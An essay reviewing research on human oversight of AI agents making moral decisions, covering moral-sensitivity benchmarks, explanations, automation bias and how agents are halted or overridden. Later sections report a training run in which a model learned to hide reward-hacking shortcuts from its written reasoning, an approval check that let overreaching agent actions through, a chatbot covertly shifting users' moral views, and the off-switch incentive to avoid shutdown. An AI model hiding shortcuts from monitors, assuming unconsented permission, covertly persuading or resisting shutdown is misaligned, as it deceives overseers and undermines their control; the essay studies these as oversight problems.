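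Kilov and colleagues first tested six models on twelve published stories. No model did worse than ordinary people on any part of the task, and four did better at identifying the relevant features. The researchers then used twelve new stories that had less morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. On these, three of the six models did worse than ordinary people at finding the relevant features, but none did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. For these models, noticing the relevant features seems to have been harder than the reasoning that followed.

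The differences were modest. Even with the largest, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judges would prefer the model's list of features to the human one about 41% of the time. The researchers had also picked the best human answer to each story, which made the comparison harder for the models. Even so, the results are evidence against the assumption that noticing a moral issue must be easier for an agent than reasoning about one.

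An agent could do without moral knowledge by alerting the person to anything unfamiliar. The drone would then report the procession because its orders did not mention one. This would work where surprises are rare, but in a busy town it would swamp the operator with alarms. Designers can also limit what the agent is likely to meet. The Harpy, a weapon that searches for radar installations and attacks them without further orders, flies for at most two hours and is not meant for cities, so the person who launches it has less to foresee. A broad sense of morality, or even a short list of features, may be enough in such settings. In more varied settings, the agent has to understand more about why things matter to people.

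### How well people keep watch

The alternative is to rely on the person to notice. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that people who have too much or too little to do will miss moral decisions, but they offer this as an argument, not a finding. The firefighting experiment provides some data. Its 72 participants worked with both robots and could take back any decision a robot had kept. The more autonomous robot kept decisions that scored between 4.2 and 5.0, which by the comfort measure belonged to people. Participants took back only 27% of these on average, though this varied widely between people. When asked afterwards, only 53% had noticed that the robots differed, even though one had given them nearly four times as many decisions as the other.

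These figures don't show that people failed to see the moral side of the other 73%, because the robot displayed the predicted moral sensitivity each time it kept a decision. In interviews, those who had left decisions with the robots mostly said they trusted them and found them competent, so they may have noticed that a decision was sensitive and judged that the robot could handle it. What the robot explained also affected how often people stepped in. Still, the result should worry a designer who counts on a supervisor to correct a robot's misses, because a supervisor will usually have less help than these participants did.

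The experiment also provides little evidence about vigilance in the usual sense, which is staying alert through a long, uneventful watch. Each task lasted at most 15 minutes and was full of fires and victims. A surgeon who monitors a robot for hours, or a drone operator on a quiet night, has a much duller job and can be expected to miss more.

Lack of expertise may be a smaller problem than lack of attention. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, professional philosophers were no better than ordinary people at picking out the morally relevant features of a story. But both groups could read at their own pace and knew that they were looking for moral features, and a supervisor has neither advantage.

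### Issues that nobody has pointed out to a language model

An agent built on a language model isn't limited to three measurements and could in principle recognise a funeral procession or a mother's plea, but it might not do so unprompted. Recent studies give very different impressions, largely because only some ask the model to look for moral issues.

Models do well when researchers ask them to list what matters in a moral dilemma. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used 100 dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Lists written by three leading models captured 84–89% of those points, while the models' ordinary written analyses had captured only 68–72%. The gap was wider for four much smaller models, at 81–86% against 53–58%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify more of what matters than their free answers show,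 and that a good analysis need not mention everything. This is a fair defence of an essay but less reassuring for a surgical robot, because being able to list the patient's wish when asked is no help if the robot doesn't raise it.

Long lists also have a drawback. Even in cases selected because the philosophers seemed to have listed many points that the models missed, the models listed more than twice as many that the philosophers missed. Some of these extra points may be insights, but many would be needless alarms to a surgeon in the middle of an operation.

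*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) revisits the problem of irrelevant detail. It uses "moral sensitivity" to mean the ability to identify morally relevant features and act on them. The researchers gave eight newer models 1,000 cases, with and without distractions such as an unrelated story or an old chat, and asked them to list the morally relevant features each time. The distractions often changed the length of the list but had little effect on its content. On a measure where 1 means identical, the lists with and without distractions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

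This result is more hopeful than the one from 2025, but it concerns consistency. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model producing the same generic list every time would get a perfect score without being sensitive to anything. A model that overlooked the patient's wish both with and without distractions would also look stable.

Models make much worse moral decisions when nobody mentions morality. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models book outings for enthusiastic customers. One customer asked for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where the options included a bullfight, a flamenco show and a tour of the cathedral. Across 13 such scenarios, an agent that chose at random would have avoided harm to animals 65% of the time. The best model did so 64.7% of the time, and the worst two 19%. Telling the models in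 their instructions that they worked for a company that cared about people, animals and places raised the rates by between 17 and 77 percentage points. So the models could take animals into account, but mostly didn't until their instructions prompted them to.

The comparison with chance exaggerates the failure, because the researchers wrote the scenarios so that the harmful outing was the closest match to the request. An agent that only tried to please the customer would score below 65%, and nobody has measured how human travel agents would do. Many people would see nothing wrong with visiting a marine park, so what counts as a failure depends partly on one's view of animals.

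The differences between scenarios may be more informative than the average. Models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to avoid an activity more often when criticism of animal welfare made up a larger share of the public discussion about it (a rank correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios). If models learn what is morally important from what people argue about, they will be worst at noticing moral problems in widespread practices that few people have questioned. A human supervisor is likely to miss those problems too.

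Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, kept a moral dilemma and a person's demographic group the same and changed only how the text conveyed the group. Harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points when models had to infer the group instead of reading it from an explicit label. The increase remained even when the models inferred the group correctly, so they had the relevant fact but responded to it less carefully.

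*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of failure at each of Sternberg's steps. In this game, language models drive tractors to collect corn. When an animal blocks the way, the tractor stops and the model chooses between driving over it, which uses no extra fuel, and going around it, which usually uses a little. When the game scored the crew on morality, among other things, five of the six reasoning models compared drove over fewer than 6% of the animals. When morality was not mentioned, all six drove over at least 84%.

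The models' written reasoning suggests different causes. Claude Haiku 4.5 described a pig as "just an obstacle" and didn't mention morality, missing the moral side of the situation. DeepSeek V3.1 saw a possible moral issue but judged it not worth acting on. It considered whether it was supposed to avoid animals, found no penalty for hitting them, and drove on.

Every model also took corn from a neighbour's field, and mentioning morality made no significant difference to how much they took. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that this is because the game never stopped the tractor to present the theft as a choice, as it did for each animal. The models picked the neighbour's corn from a list of destinations. In Sternberg's terms, they may not have recognised that there was anything to respond to. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acted, so these diagnoses are tentative.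 If they are right, a prompt that stops the work may help with an issue the agent would otherwise pass over, but it won't help if the agent sees the issue and considers it trivial.

A model that does well at one step can do badly at another. Of the four models that took both the travel test and the tractor test, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at avoiding harms that nothing in the request pointed to, but the worst at accepting a loss to avoid an animal right in front of it.

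Reminding an agent about morality is easy, but operating instructions can weaken the effect. The instructions in the tractor game included four lines about how the vehicle worked, none of which mentioned animals. With morality still among the scoring criteria, removing those lines cut the share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over from 18% to about 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39% to about 4%. Replacing them with neutral text of the same length gave the same low rates, so the length of the instructions was not the cause. A surgical robot's instructions would consist mostly of such operating details. A hospital would therefore need to test whether the robot notices moral issues with its full working instructions and without being told to look for them.

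## What the agent must explain, and whether explanations help

Noticing a moral decision helps only if the person making it understands what is at stake. A surgeon called in from another room needs to know what the patient asked for and what the repair would do, while a surgeon deciding whether to leave a choice to the robot needs to know how the robot reached its conclusion. An explanation that meets one of these needs may not meet the other.

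### What to explain, and in what form

In their 2021 triage study, van der Waa and colleagues distinguish between explaining a decision the agent is about to make, advice it gives to a person who will decide, and why it allocated a decision to the person or to itself. These explanations concern the agent's reasoning, whereas explaining the moral context, as in the supported and coactive patterns, means describing the people affected, including what they want and what each option would do to them.

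Explanations also differ in form. A confidence explanation shows how sure the agent is, ideally with its record in similar cases. A feature attribution shows which facts influenced the agent and how strongly. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing one option over another. Verhagen and colleagues add a form that lists the likely good and bad consequences of each option.

The triage simulation of van der Waa and colleagues can illustrate all four. Its agent sends each patient to intensive care, to a general ward or home. Severe symptoms count for 3 points, average ones for 2 and mild ones for 1. The doctor says beforehand whether age, profession, gender or family situation should affect priority, and each of these preferences adds or subtracts a quarter of a point. Patients with at least 2.5 points qualify for intensive care.

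Suppose the doctor gave priority to people under 60 and people with children. A 45-year-old mother with average symptoms scores 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. A childless man of 70 with severe symptoms scores 3 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.5. Only one intensive care bed is left, and the agent hands tied cases to the doctor. It could explain this one as follows (the survival chances and the agent's record are invented):

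| Form | What the doctor might see | What it tells the doctor | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Doctors agreed that 9 of the last 10 ties were theirs to decide | Whether to trust the handover | A glance, but much longer if the doctor reviews the old cases |
| Feature attribution | Woman: symptoms 2, age +0.25, children +0.25. Man: symptoms 3, age −0.25, no children −0.25 | Which facts counted, but not why they should | Short, especially as a bar chart |
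| Contrast | The woman qualifies for intensive care rather than the ward only because of the priorities for age and children | What produced the tie | A sentence or two, plus the time to name the alternative if it isn't obvious |
| Consequences | Man: 60% chance of survival with the bed, 20% without. Woman: 95% with, 80% without | What is at stake for each patient | Four figures to compare |

The feature attribution has enough information to work out why the patients are tied, but a hurried doctor may notice only that symptoms have the largest numbers. The contrast shows that the doctor's own answers to the questionnaire tied a moderately ill patient with a severely ill one. A doctor who had not foreseen this might want to change the answers. The consequences are the most useful for choosing between the patients, but they don't show that the questionnaire affected the result.

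Van der Waa and colleagues recommend explaining an allocation with a contrast, because the alternative is always that the other member of the team decides. For an agent's own decisions they prefer feature attributions, which don't require the agent to guess what alternative the person has in mind. An attribution can also reveal a bias, such as giving weight to marital status when the guidelines forbid it. But people interpret attributions differently, and some attributions are unreliable or misleading and create false trust. The professionals in the triage study mostly had too little time to read the explanations, and some asked for pictures instead of text.

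### The firefighting experiment

Verhagen and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation in the office-fire simulation, with its cautious robot and its more autonomous one. Each participant saw only one kind. Every message described the situation and the options, named who would decide, and gave the predicted moral sensitivity. Some participants saw only this information. Others also saw a feature attribution, which showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the score, starting from the average. The rest also saw possible good and bad consequences of both options, in a similar layout.

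After each task, participants rated how much they trusted the robot's competence (its "capacity") and its morality, using eight one-word items for each, scored from 0 to 7. They also rated how much they agreed with the robot's allocation of decisions. The software recorded every time they overrode an allocation, either by taking a decision back or by giving one to the robot.

People who saw consequences took back more decisions than either of the other groups. With the more autonomous robot, the share they took back rose once the sensitivity score passed 4.1, close to the point where people on average became uncomfortable with a robot deciding. In the other groups, the share stayed flat however sensitive the decision was. Explaining consequences seems to have helped people step in where, by the researchers' standard, they should have.

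The kind of explanation had a small effect on what people did with an allocation (Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.086). This analysis treated every decision as independent, although each participant faced many. A comparison that accounted for this still found a difference (p < 0.05).

Verhagen and colleagues think seeing the consequences of a decision reminds people of their responsibility for what happens next. In interviews with 22 participants, only those who had seen consequences or feature attributions gave control and responsibility as reasons for taking decisions back. One participant who had seen consequences said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions".

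It is also possible that reading about deaths and injuries makes any decision look serious. Participants who saw consequences took somewhat more decisions back from the robots at most of the lower scores too, where the researchers counted this as inefficient. The experiment can't show whether the extra interventions were wise, because nearly everyone did well. Teams rescued between 82% and 100% of the victims, and neither the explanations nor the robots' autonomy made a significant difference to how many they rescued.

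Explanations did not significantly affect either kind of trust. They also did not significantly affect how much people said they agreed with the allocations, even though those who saw consequences overrode more allocations.

The robot's autonomy mattered more. Participants rated the cautious robot higher on moral trust (5.8 versus 5.4), but capacity trust didn't differ significantly. They also overrode the cautious robot's allocations less often and scored higher on a measure of meaningful human control.

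Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer being more involved to giving the robot more autonomy. The evidence for this preference is weaker than for the trust ratings. Only about half of the participants noticed that the robots differed, and of those 38, 22 preferred the cautious robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference.

The participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts. At least 67 of the 72 had a university degree, and 68 were under 35. An experienced fire officer might need less reminding that people could die, and might recognize more quickly when a listed consequence was unlikely.

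### How the control score works

To measure meaningful human control, Verhagen and colleagues combined five components, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- how well participants felt they could keep an overview and decide under time pressure
- how many questions they answered correctly about the fire
- how many questions they answered correctly about the robot
- how often they were right to override an allocation or leave it alone
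- how they rated their own and the robot's moral responsibility

The score is the lowest of the five. The idea is that being in control requires both understanding and stepping in. Participants scored 50.6% on average with the cautious robot and 46.9% with the more autonomous one (p < 0.05).

Taking the minimum hides any improvement in a component that wasn't the lowest. Suppose someone scores 0.5 on the questions about the robot and 0.6 on overriding. If seeing consequences raises the overriding score to 0.9, the control score is still 0.5. This may be partly why explanations had no significant effect on control. Overriding was the weakest component in 4% of cases when people saw consequences, compared with 16% when they saw no additional information. But the feeling of control was the weakest component more often (24% against 16%), probably because taking decisions back is more work.

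Knowledge of the robot was most often the weakest component, in 39% of cases. Participants had to answer questions such as which victim the robot had found in a particular office. Someone could forget that and still control the robot's moral decisions. With eight such questions per task, each answer counted for 12.5 percentage points, more than three times the gap between the two robots.

The rules for overriding raise a more serious problem, because they differ between the robots. This is what counted as correct:

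| Predicted moral sensitivity | With the cautious robot | With the more autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.5 | Leave the decision with the robot | Leave the decision with the robot |
| 3.6 to 4.1 | Keep the decision | Leave the decision with the robot |
| 4.2 to 5.0 | Keep the decision | Take the decision back |
| Above 5.0 | Keep the decision | Keep the decision |

The scoring rules use the comfort threshold of 4.2 for the more autonomous robot's allocations, but the cautious robot's own threshold of 3.5 for its allocations. So a participant who never overrode either robot got full marks with the cautious one, but lost marks with the more autonomous one for every decision between 4.2 and 5.0. A participant who gave the cautious robot a decision scored at 3.8 was marked wrong, although the robot could have made that decision under the comfort threshold.

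The experiment was meant to test whether people have less control over a robot that keeps more decisions, but its rules already build in much of the answer. There is still a case for treating the robots differently, because a robot that keeps sensitive decisions requires more of its supervisor, and participants left most of those decisions with it.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much these rules mattered. Overriding was the weakest component in about 19% of cases with the more autonomous robot and 1% with the cautious one. To account for the whole gap of 3.7 points, the rules would have had to lower the affected scores by about 19 points on average. Scores typically varied by only about 12 points between people, so the rules probably don't explain the entire gap. A much smaller reduction could still have made the difference statistically significant. Scoring both robots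 against 4.2 would show whether it did. The finding on moral trust is more secure because it doesn't depend on these rules.

*Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, a Delft thesis, also suggests that explanations can improve understanding without improving a sense of control. It tested explanations that combined likely consequences with counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened otherwise. These explanations made people more aware of the situation and better at predicting what would come next. They had no significant effect on how much control people felt, although more aware people tended to feel more in control. Participants preferred the counterfactuals to the consequences.

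In the earlier *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues studied teams of people and agents that fetched coloured blocks in a set order. The players could not see each other, so knowing what a teammate was doing should have prevented wasted trips. Explanations improved people's experience of the task but didn't always improve the team's performance.

### Choosing the context can mean choosing the outcome

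A person who hasn't followed the work depends most on the agent's account of it and is least able to notice what the account leaves out. In the triage example, a doctor who has spent the day with both patients could correct a one-sided summary, but one who has just arrived could not.

The agent can steer the choice without saying anything false. With the invented survival chances, the bed would raise the man's chance by 40 percentage points and the woman's by 15, which favours giving it to the man. But if the man would live another 12 years after surviving and the woman another 40, the bed would add 0.40 × 12 = 4.8 expected years for him and 0.15 × 40 = 6 for her, which favours giving it to the woman. Both summaries use the same predictions. An agent that reports only one has made much of the moral decision, even if the doctor signs the order.

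Giving both summaries would be fairer, but they would take longer to read. Other facts could always be relevant too, such as how long each patient has waited, so someone has to decide what to include. In the firefighting experiment, the researchers wrote the consequences before the study and gave good and bad ones for both options. A hospital could similarly have its ethics committee check a fixed list of consequences in advance. Checking would be much harder if the agent wrote a new explanation for each case.

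### Automation bias

Automation bias can keep people from questioning a one-sided explanation. It is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it occurs in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but its strength varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their choices. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error, following incorrect advice and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The second is especially likely in the coactive pattern, where the person sees only what the agent brings to them.

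A 2017 meta-analysis, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that wrong advice from decision-support software made clinicians 26% more likely to make an incorrect judgement. If they would otherwise have misjudged 20 cases in 100, they would misjudge about 25. The estimate rests on limited research into tasks such as reading electrocardiograms, where judgements can be checked against a right answer. A choice between two patients usually has no such answer, so researchers can't count the errors.

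People who know the work may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not find it all tested experts on realistic tasks, and the few studies that did find it under those conditions found much weaker evidence. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the advice. Surgeons have a strong incentive to check, but they may have little time.

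The triage study is less reassuring. Its seven participants were health care professionals, and the task resembled their work. When the agent's advice differed from their own opinion, many took this as a sign that they should change their decision. The advice came from ten people without medical expertise, who had assigned care to each patient as if there were no shortage of beds. But these participants assumed it showed what doctors generally do, and one explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". A sentence about its source might have been more useful than a detailed account of how the agent had weighed each patient's symptoms.

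### When the advice is moral

Several recent experiments suggest that AI can change people's moral judgements as well as their factual ones. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), advice about whether to sacrifice one life to save five swayed people whether or not it came with an argument. If a bare recommendation works as well as a reasoned one, people may not be weighing the reasons, and adding an explanation won't necessarily make them do so.

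In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people received arguments against the judgement they had just made in two similar dilemmas. About 32% reversed their judgement in one and 37% in the other. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is often sensible, so these figures measure influence but not necessarily harm.

Hidden influence is harder to justify. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their views. Their judgements moved in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient. The shifts were large, at 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and had grown two weeks later. Conversations with a neutral chatbot produced no change. Participants didn't realise that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them,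 and found the two equally convincing.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, found a less durable effect. Robot advisers influenced people about as much as human advisers did, even after people had worked with them for some time. But people often moved back towards their original preference when they heard another view. The effect may have been less durable because these participants got separate recommendations, while the chatbot's participants had a conversation aimed at changing their minds. A surgical robot's explanation would usually be more like a recommendation, but the surgeon may have to act before hearing another view.

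Liu and Moore found in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* that people were more willing to act on an AI system's moral verdict when it fitted their existing beliefs, and when they had a positive view of AI in general. A biased account of the moral context may therefore most influence a surgeon who already leans the same way and has the least reason to question it.

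Deferring to the machine might be reasonable if its moral advice is good. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared advice from GPT-4, a 2023 model, with answers from the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Their 187 judges, who included laypeople, business students, scholars and clergy, rated the two about equally useful. In a direct choice, 57% preferred the AI's advice. But the judges were reading other people's published dilemmas, which already included the relevant facts. In an operating theatre, the robot would also select the facts, and a surgeon could find its advice sensible without knowing which facts were missing.

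### Ways to reduce the influence

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations reduce automation bias, though designers often propose them as a remedy. Studies cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. This suggests that explanations will help more with some parts of the moral context than others. A surgeon can check a patient's recorded wish in seconds if the robot displays the document itself. A prediction about the patient's quality of life in five years is much harder to check, so explaining it may only make it more persuasive.

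Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. In the coactive pattern, the robot could present the patient's wish and the options, then wait for the surgeon's provisional choice before recommending an option. This would make the recommendation less influential, but it wouldn't correct a biased selection of facts, because the surgeon would have seen those facts before choosing. The extra step also takes time, which may rule it out for urgent decisions.

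The triage simulation shows how a similar idea can go wrong. Its agent could present an explanation when the person rejected its advice. The explanation may alert a doctor to something they overlooked, but a doctor who agrees with bad advice doesn't get one. Disagreeing therefore takes more effort than agreeing, which could strengthen the bias. Asking for a reason in a random sample of cases, whatever the doctor chose, would treat both choices alike.

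Another option is to provide a competing view. The rebound in *Robots in the moral loop* suggests that a second adviser, or an argument for each option, could undo some of the first adviser's influence. The firefighting experiment presented consequences in this balanced format, and people who saw them became more willing to overrule the robots. But if a single agent wrote both arguments, people would still be hearing from only one source.

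Training may help too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests giving users accurate expectations of how well a system performs, and notes that their early experiences strongly affect how they use it later. During training, a hospital could show surgeons the robot leaving out an important fact, so that they learn to look for omissions. Asking surgeons afterwards whether they understood the explanation would be a poor test of the training. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, fluent AI assistance can leave people feeling they understand a great deal when they have learned very little.

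### Whether explanations match the agent's reasoning

All three team designs in the triage study require the agent's explanations to accurately reflect its reasoning. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that if an agent allocates decisions badly and also explains itself inaccurately, people can't see that it has kept a decision it was not designed to make. People would then have no reason to take the decision back, even though they could.

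It is easy to explain a simple formula accurately. The firefighting robots' scores were sums of separate effects, so the feature attributions could show how each score was produced. The robots did not use consequences to allocate decisions, yet explaining the consequences changed what people did, while the feature attributions made no significant difference.

This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because a person choosing between two options needs true information about them, whatever its source, while a person judging whether to trust the robot with the choice needs to know what the robot took into account. Suppose the trapped woman has asked the robot to leave her and look for her son, and the supervisor has heard her over the radio. A list of consequences for her rescue would look complete even if the robot had ignored her request. The supervisor could see that it had from a feature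 attribution showing only time, temperature and distance.

Language models are harder to check. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out what drove the decision, so a supervisor who takes it as a record of why the model acted may be misled. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The model sometimes took shortcuts that earned a good score without properly doing the task. Training penalised these shortcuts when they appeared in its written reasoning.

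According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts it took, unmentioned ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without the penalty on the written reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

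The run was small and didn't involve moral decisions, but the same thing could happen in a hospital. If staff marked a surgical robot down whenever it wrote that it had put speed before the patient's wish, the robot could learn to get better marks by leaving that out of its explanations, while still ignoring the wish.

A hospital could check the robot's explanation against its behavior by running the same simulated operation twice, once with the patient's wish on file and once without. If the robot made the same choice both times but cited the wish as its deciding reason in the first run, the explanation would be false.

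## Halting, resuming and overriding the agent

A surgeon who discovers that the robot has ignored the patient's wish needs a way to act on that discovery. "Override" can mean several things here, and a robot that allows one kind of intervention may not allow another:

| Intervention | Example | What the agent must be able to do | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting the work | The surgeon stops the robot during a cut | Reach a condition in which it can safely wait | Person, or agent when it meets a limit |
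| Vetoing an action | The surgeon forbids the repair before it begins | Announce the action early enough, then wait | Person, after the agent's announcement |
| Reversing an action | The surgeon has the robot remove a clip it has placed | Keep a record of what it did, and undo it | Person |
| Taking over the task | The surgeon operates by remote control | Give up the controls and pass on its progress and current dangers | Either |
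| Taking back one decision | The surgeon decides about the repair and leaves the rest to the robot | Separate that decision from its other work | Person |
| Letting the agent resume | The robot continues after the surgeon's choice | Update its plan and its picture of the patient | Person |

A veto leaves nothing to undo, but it works only if the robot announces the repair early enough for the surgeon to stop it. Reversal doesn't require advance notice, but it is impossible once the robot has made a cut. Taking over gives the surgeon the most control, but also requires the surgeon to learn the most at short notice. Taking back a single decision disturbs the work least, as long as the agent has something else to do in the meantime. During an operation, the next step usually depends on that decision, so the robot has to halt while the surgeon makes it.

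### Can an agent stop at any time?

Two of van der Waa and colleagues' patterns, human moral decision maker and supported moral decision-making, require an agent that can halt and resume "at any time". Software that ranks patients can do this easily, because the list stays as it was. A robot making an incision can stop its instruments at once, but the patient keeps bleeding and remains under anaesthetic. If an instrument is holding a vessel closed, the robot has to keep holding it, and a stop button that cut the power might release it.

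A drone uses power while hovering. Suppose its battery will last ten more minutes and the flight home takes six. The supervisor can keep it hovering for four minutes while deciding what to do, but after that it cannot get home. If it is hovering low over civilians, it may also keep filming them during that time.

Stopping can itself be a moral choice. Van der Waa and colleagues describe a critical step in brain surgery where continuing risks brain damage and aborting would greatly shorten the patient's life. A surgeon who presses the stop button at that point is choosing to abort for as long as the halt lasts.

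A more realistic requirement is that the agent can start moving at any time towards a safe state, in which it can wait without the situation quickly getting worse. Designers would have to define a safe state for each stage of the work, how long the agent needs to reach it and how long it can stay there. For the incision, it might mean finishing the last few millimetres of a cut, closing the bleeding vessels and then holding still. For the drone, it might mean climbing and circling away from people, with enough battery left to return.

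Designers also have to decide whom the safe state should protect. A drone that lands immediately is no longer a danger to other aircraft, but it may come down among the civilians. A halt meant to give someone time to decide can also favour one of the options. If the complication gets worse with every minute, a robot that stands still while the surgeon thinks gradually rules out the repair. A robot that temporarily controls the damage keeps both options open, and keeping them open is probably the best test of a safe state when the decision is a moral one. Sometimes no such state exists, so the patient and surgeon would need to agree beforehand on what the robot should do while it waits.

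### What the agent needs before it resumes

The handover patterns of van der Waa and colleagues focus on what the person needs to know, but the agent also needs an update when it gets the work back. The surgeon may have moved tissue or placed a clamp during the halt, so the robot's earlier planned path may no longer be safe.

The robot also has to be told what the surgeon decided and which later steps that decision changes. If the surgeon decides against the repair and the robot receives only a "continue" command, it will find the same complication again and either call the surgeon back or start the repair.

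It is harder to convey how far the decision extends. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners decide what to permit their AI agents, notes that these agents are designed to look for another route when a user refuses permission. This is useful if the user objected only to the method. If the surgeon refuses a clamp because it is the wrong size, the robot should propose a different one. But if the surgeon refuses it because the patient would not want the repair, a robot that proposes stitches instead is still pursuing the unwanted repair, even though it has given up the clamp. The surgeon therefore has to tell the robot whether they object to the method or the aim.

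An agent can also infer more permission than the user gave. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. A language model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the check let through about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for example by taking approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one.

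Some coding tools make the scope of an approval clearer by asking users whether it covers one action or the whole session. A surgical robot could do the same, so that approving one repair wouldn't authorise every later repair of the same kind.

### Does silence count as approval?

The naval design by van Tuijn and colleagues gives the operator both a veto and a way to reverse actions. The operator can afterwards override routine manoeuvres, such as a change of course, but only "where physically feasible", since a collision can't be undone.

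The team design pattern requires the operator's approval for safety-critical and escalatory actions. The more detailed interaction pattern also lets the agent proceed when a countdown, called "time-to-veto", runs out, so an operator who does nothing permits an action that the team design pattern would block.

Van Tuijn and colleagues also let designers lock critical tasks to "human-approved execution", so that nobody can switch them to autonomous mode during a mission. But the interaction pattern's definition of human-approved execution includes the timer, so a locked task could still go ahead without anyone approving it. They label the interaction pattern a concept and say they have not fully evaluated the claims behind the mixed design, so they can still resolve this.

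There is a case for treating silence as approval, since the operator knows the rule, can see the countdown and has a chance to object. In some emergencies, waiting for an answer can also be worse than acting on the system's best guess. For example, it would be dangerous to require a boat about to hit another vessel to hold its course until somebody responds.

However, silence looks the same whether the operator agreed, was still thinking or never saw the request. Suppose the system proposes 100 sensitive actions, of which 10 are wrong, and the operator answers 70% of the requests in time, all correctly. If silence permits the action, 3 wrong actions go ahead. If silence blocks it, no wrong actions go ahead, but 27 right ones are late. Letting silence permit the action is better only if a wrong action does less than nine times as much harm as a late one (27 ÷ 3 = 9). The design uses the same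 rule for every action, although this condition may hold for an emergency turn and is very unlikely to hold for opening fire.

Claude Code's automated check has the opposite default. After it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If the agent is running in a mode where it can't ask, the process ends. Stopping is easy to arrange for software because unfinished code can usually wait, whereas a boat at sea still has to do something. But the boat's default could be a safe state, such as moving away at low speed, rather than the escalatory action the system proposed.

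Operators can choose the execution modes before a mission, but that choice may not make their later silence consent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. For example, an operator who classed a manoeuvre as routine while planning for open water might think differently once fishing boats appeared.

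On balance, an operator's silence until a timer expires is better described as a human decision to delegate than as approval of the action. The interface could at least make that silence more informative by starting the countdown only after the operator acknowledges the request. It should also record "expired" separately from "approved", so that accident investigators don't mistake an unanswered request for a considered choice.

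### The off-switch game

The stop button has worked so far, but an agent that pursues a goal and can plan around obstacles may achieve more of its goal if nobody can stop it. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would still have reason to leave its off switch alone.

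In their game, the robot aims to do what is best for a person but isn't certain what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Being off has a value of 0.

Suppose a surgical robot estimates a 60% chance that the repair is worth +10 to the patient, and a 40% chance that it is worth −5 because it would leave the patient with a life they didn't want. Its choices then look like this:

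| The robot's choice | Repair is good (60%) | Repair is bad (40%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +10 | −5 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a surgeon who always chooses correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Asking is better by 2 points, the expected harm that the surgeon prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a robot never loses by asking a person who always chooses correctly, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

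The argument depends on the person's judgement. If the surgeon makes the wrong choice in a share *e* of cases, whether the repair is good or bad, the average value of asking falls to 6 − 8*e*. This is higher than 4 only if the surgeon is wrong less than 25% of the time. The limit is much lower for a more confident robot. If it puts the chance that the repair is good at 95%, asking is worthwhile only if the surgeon is wrong less than about 2.6% of the time.

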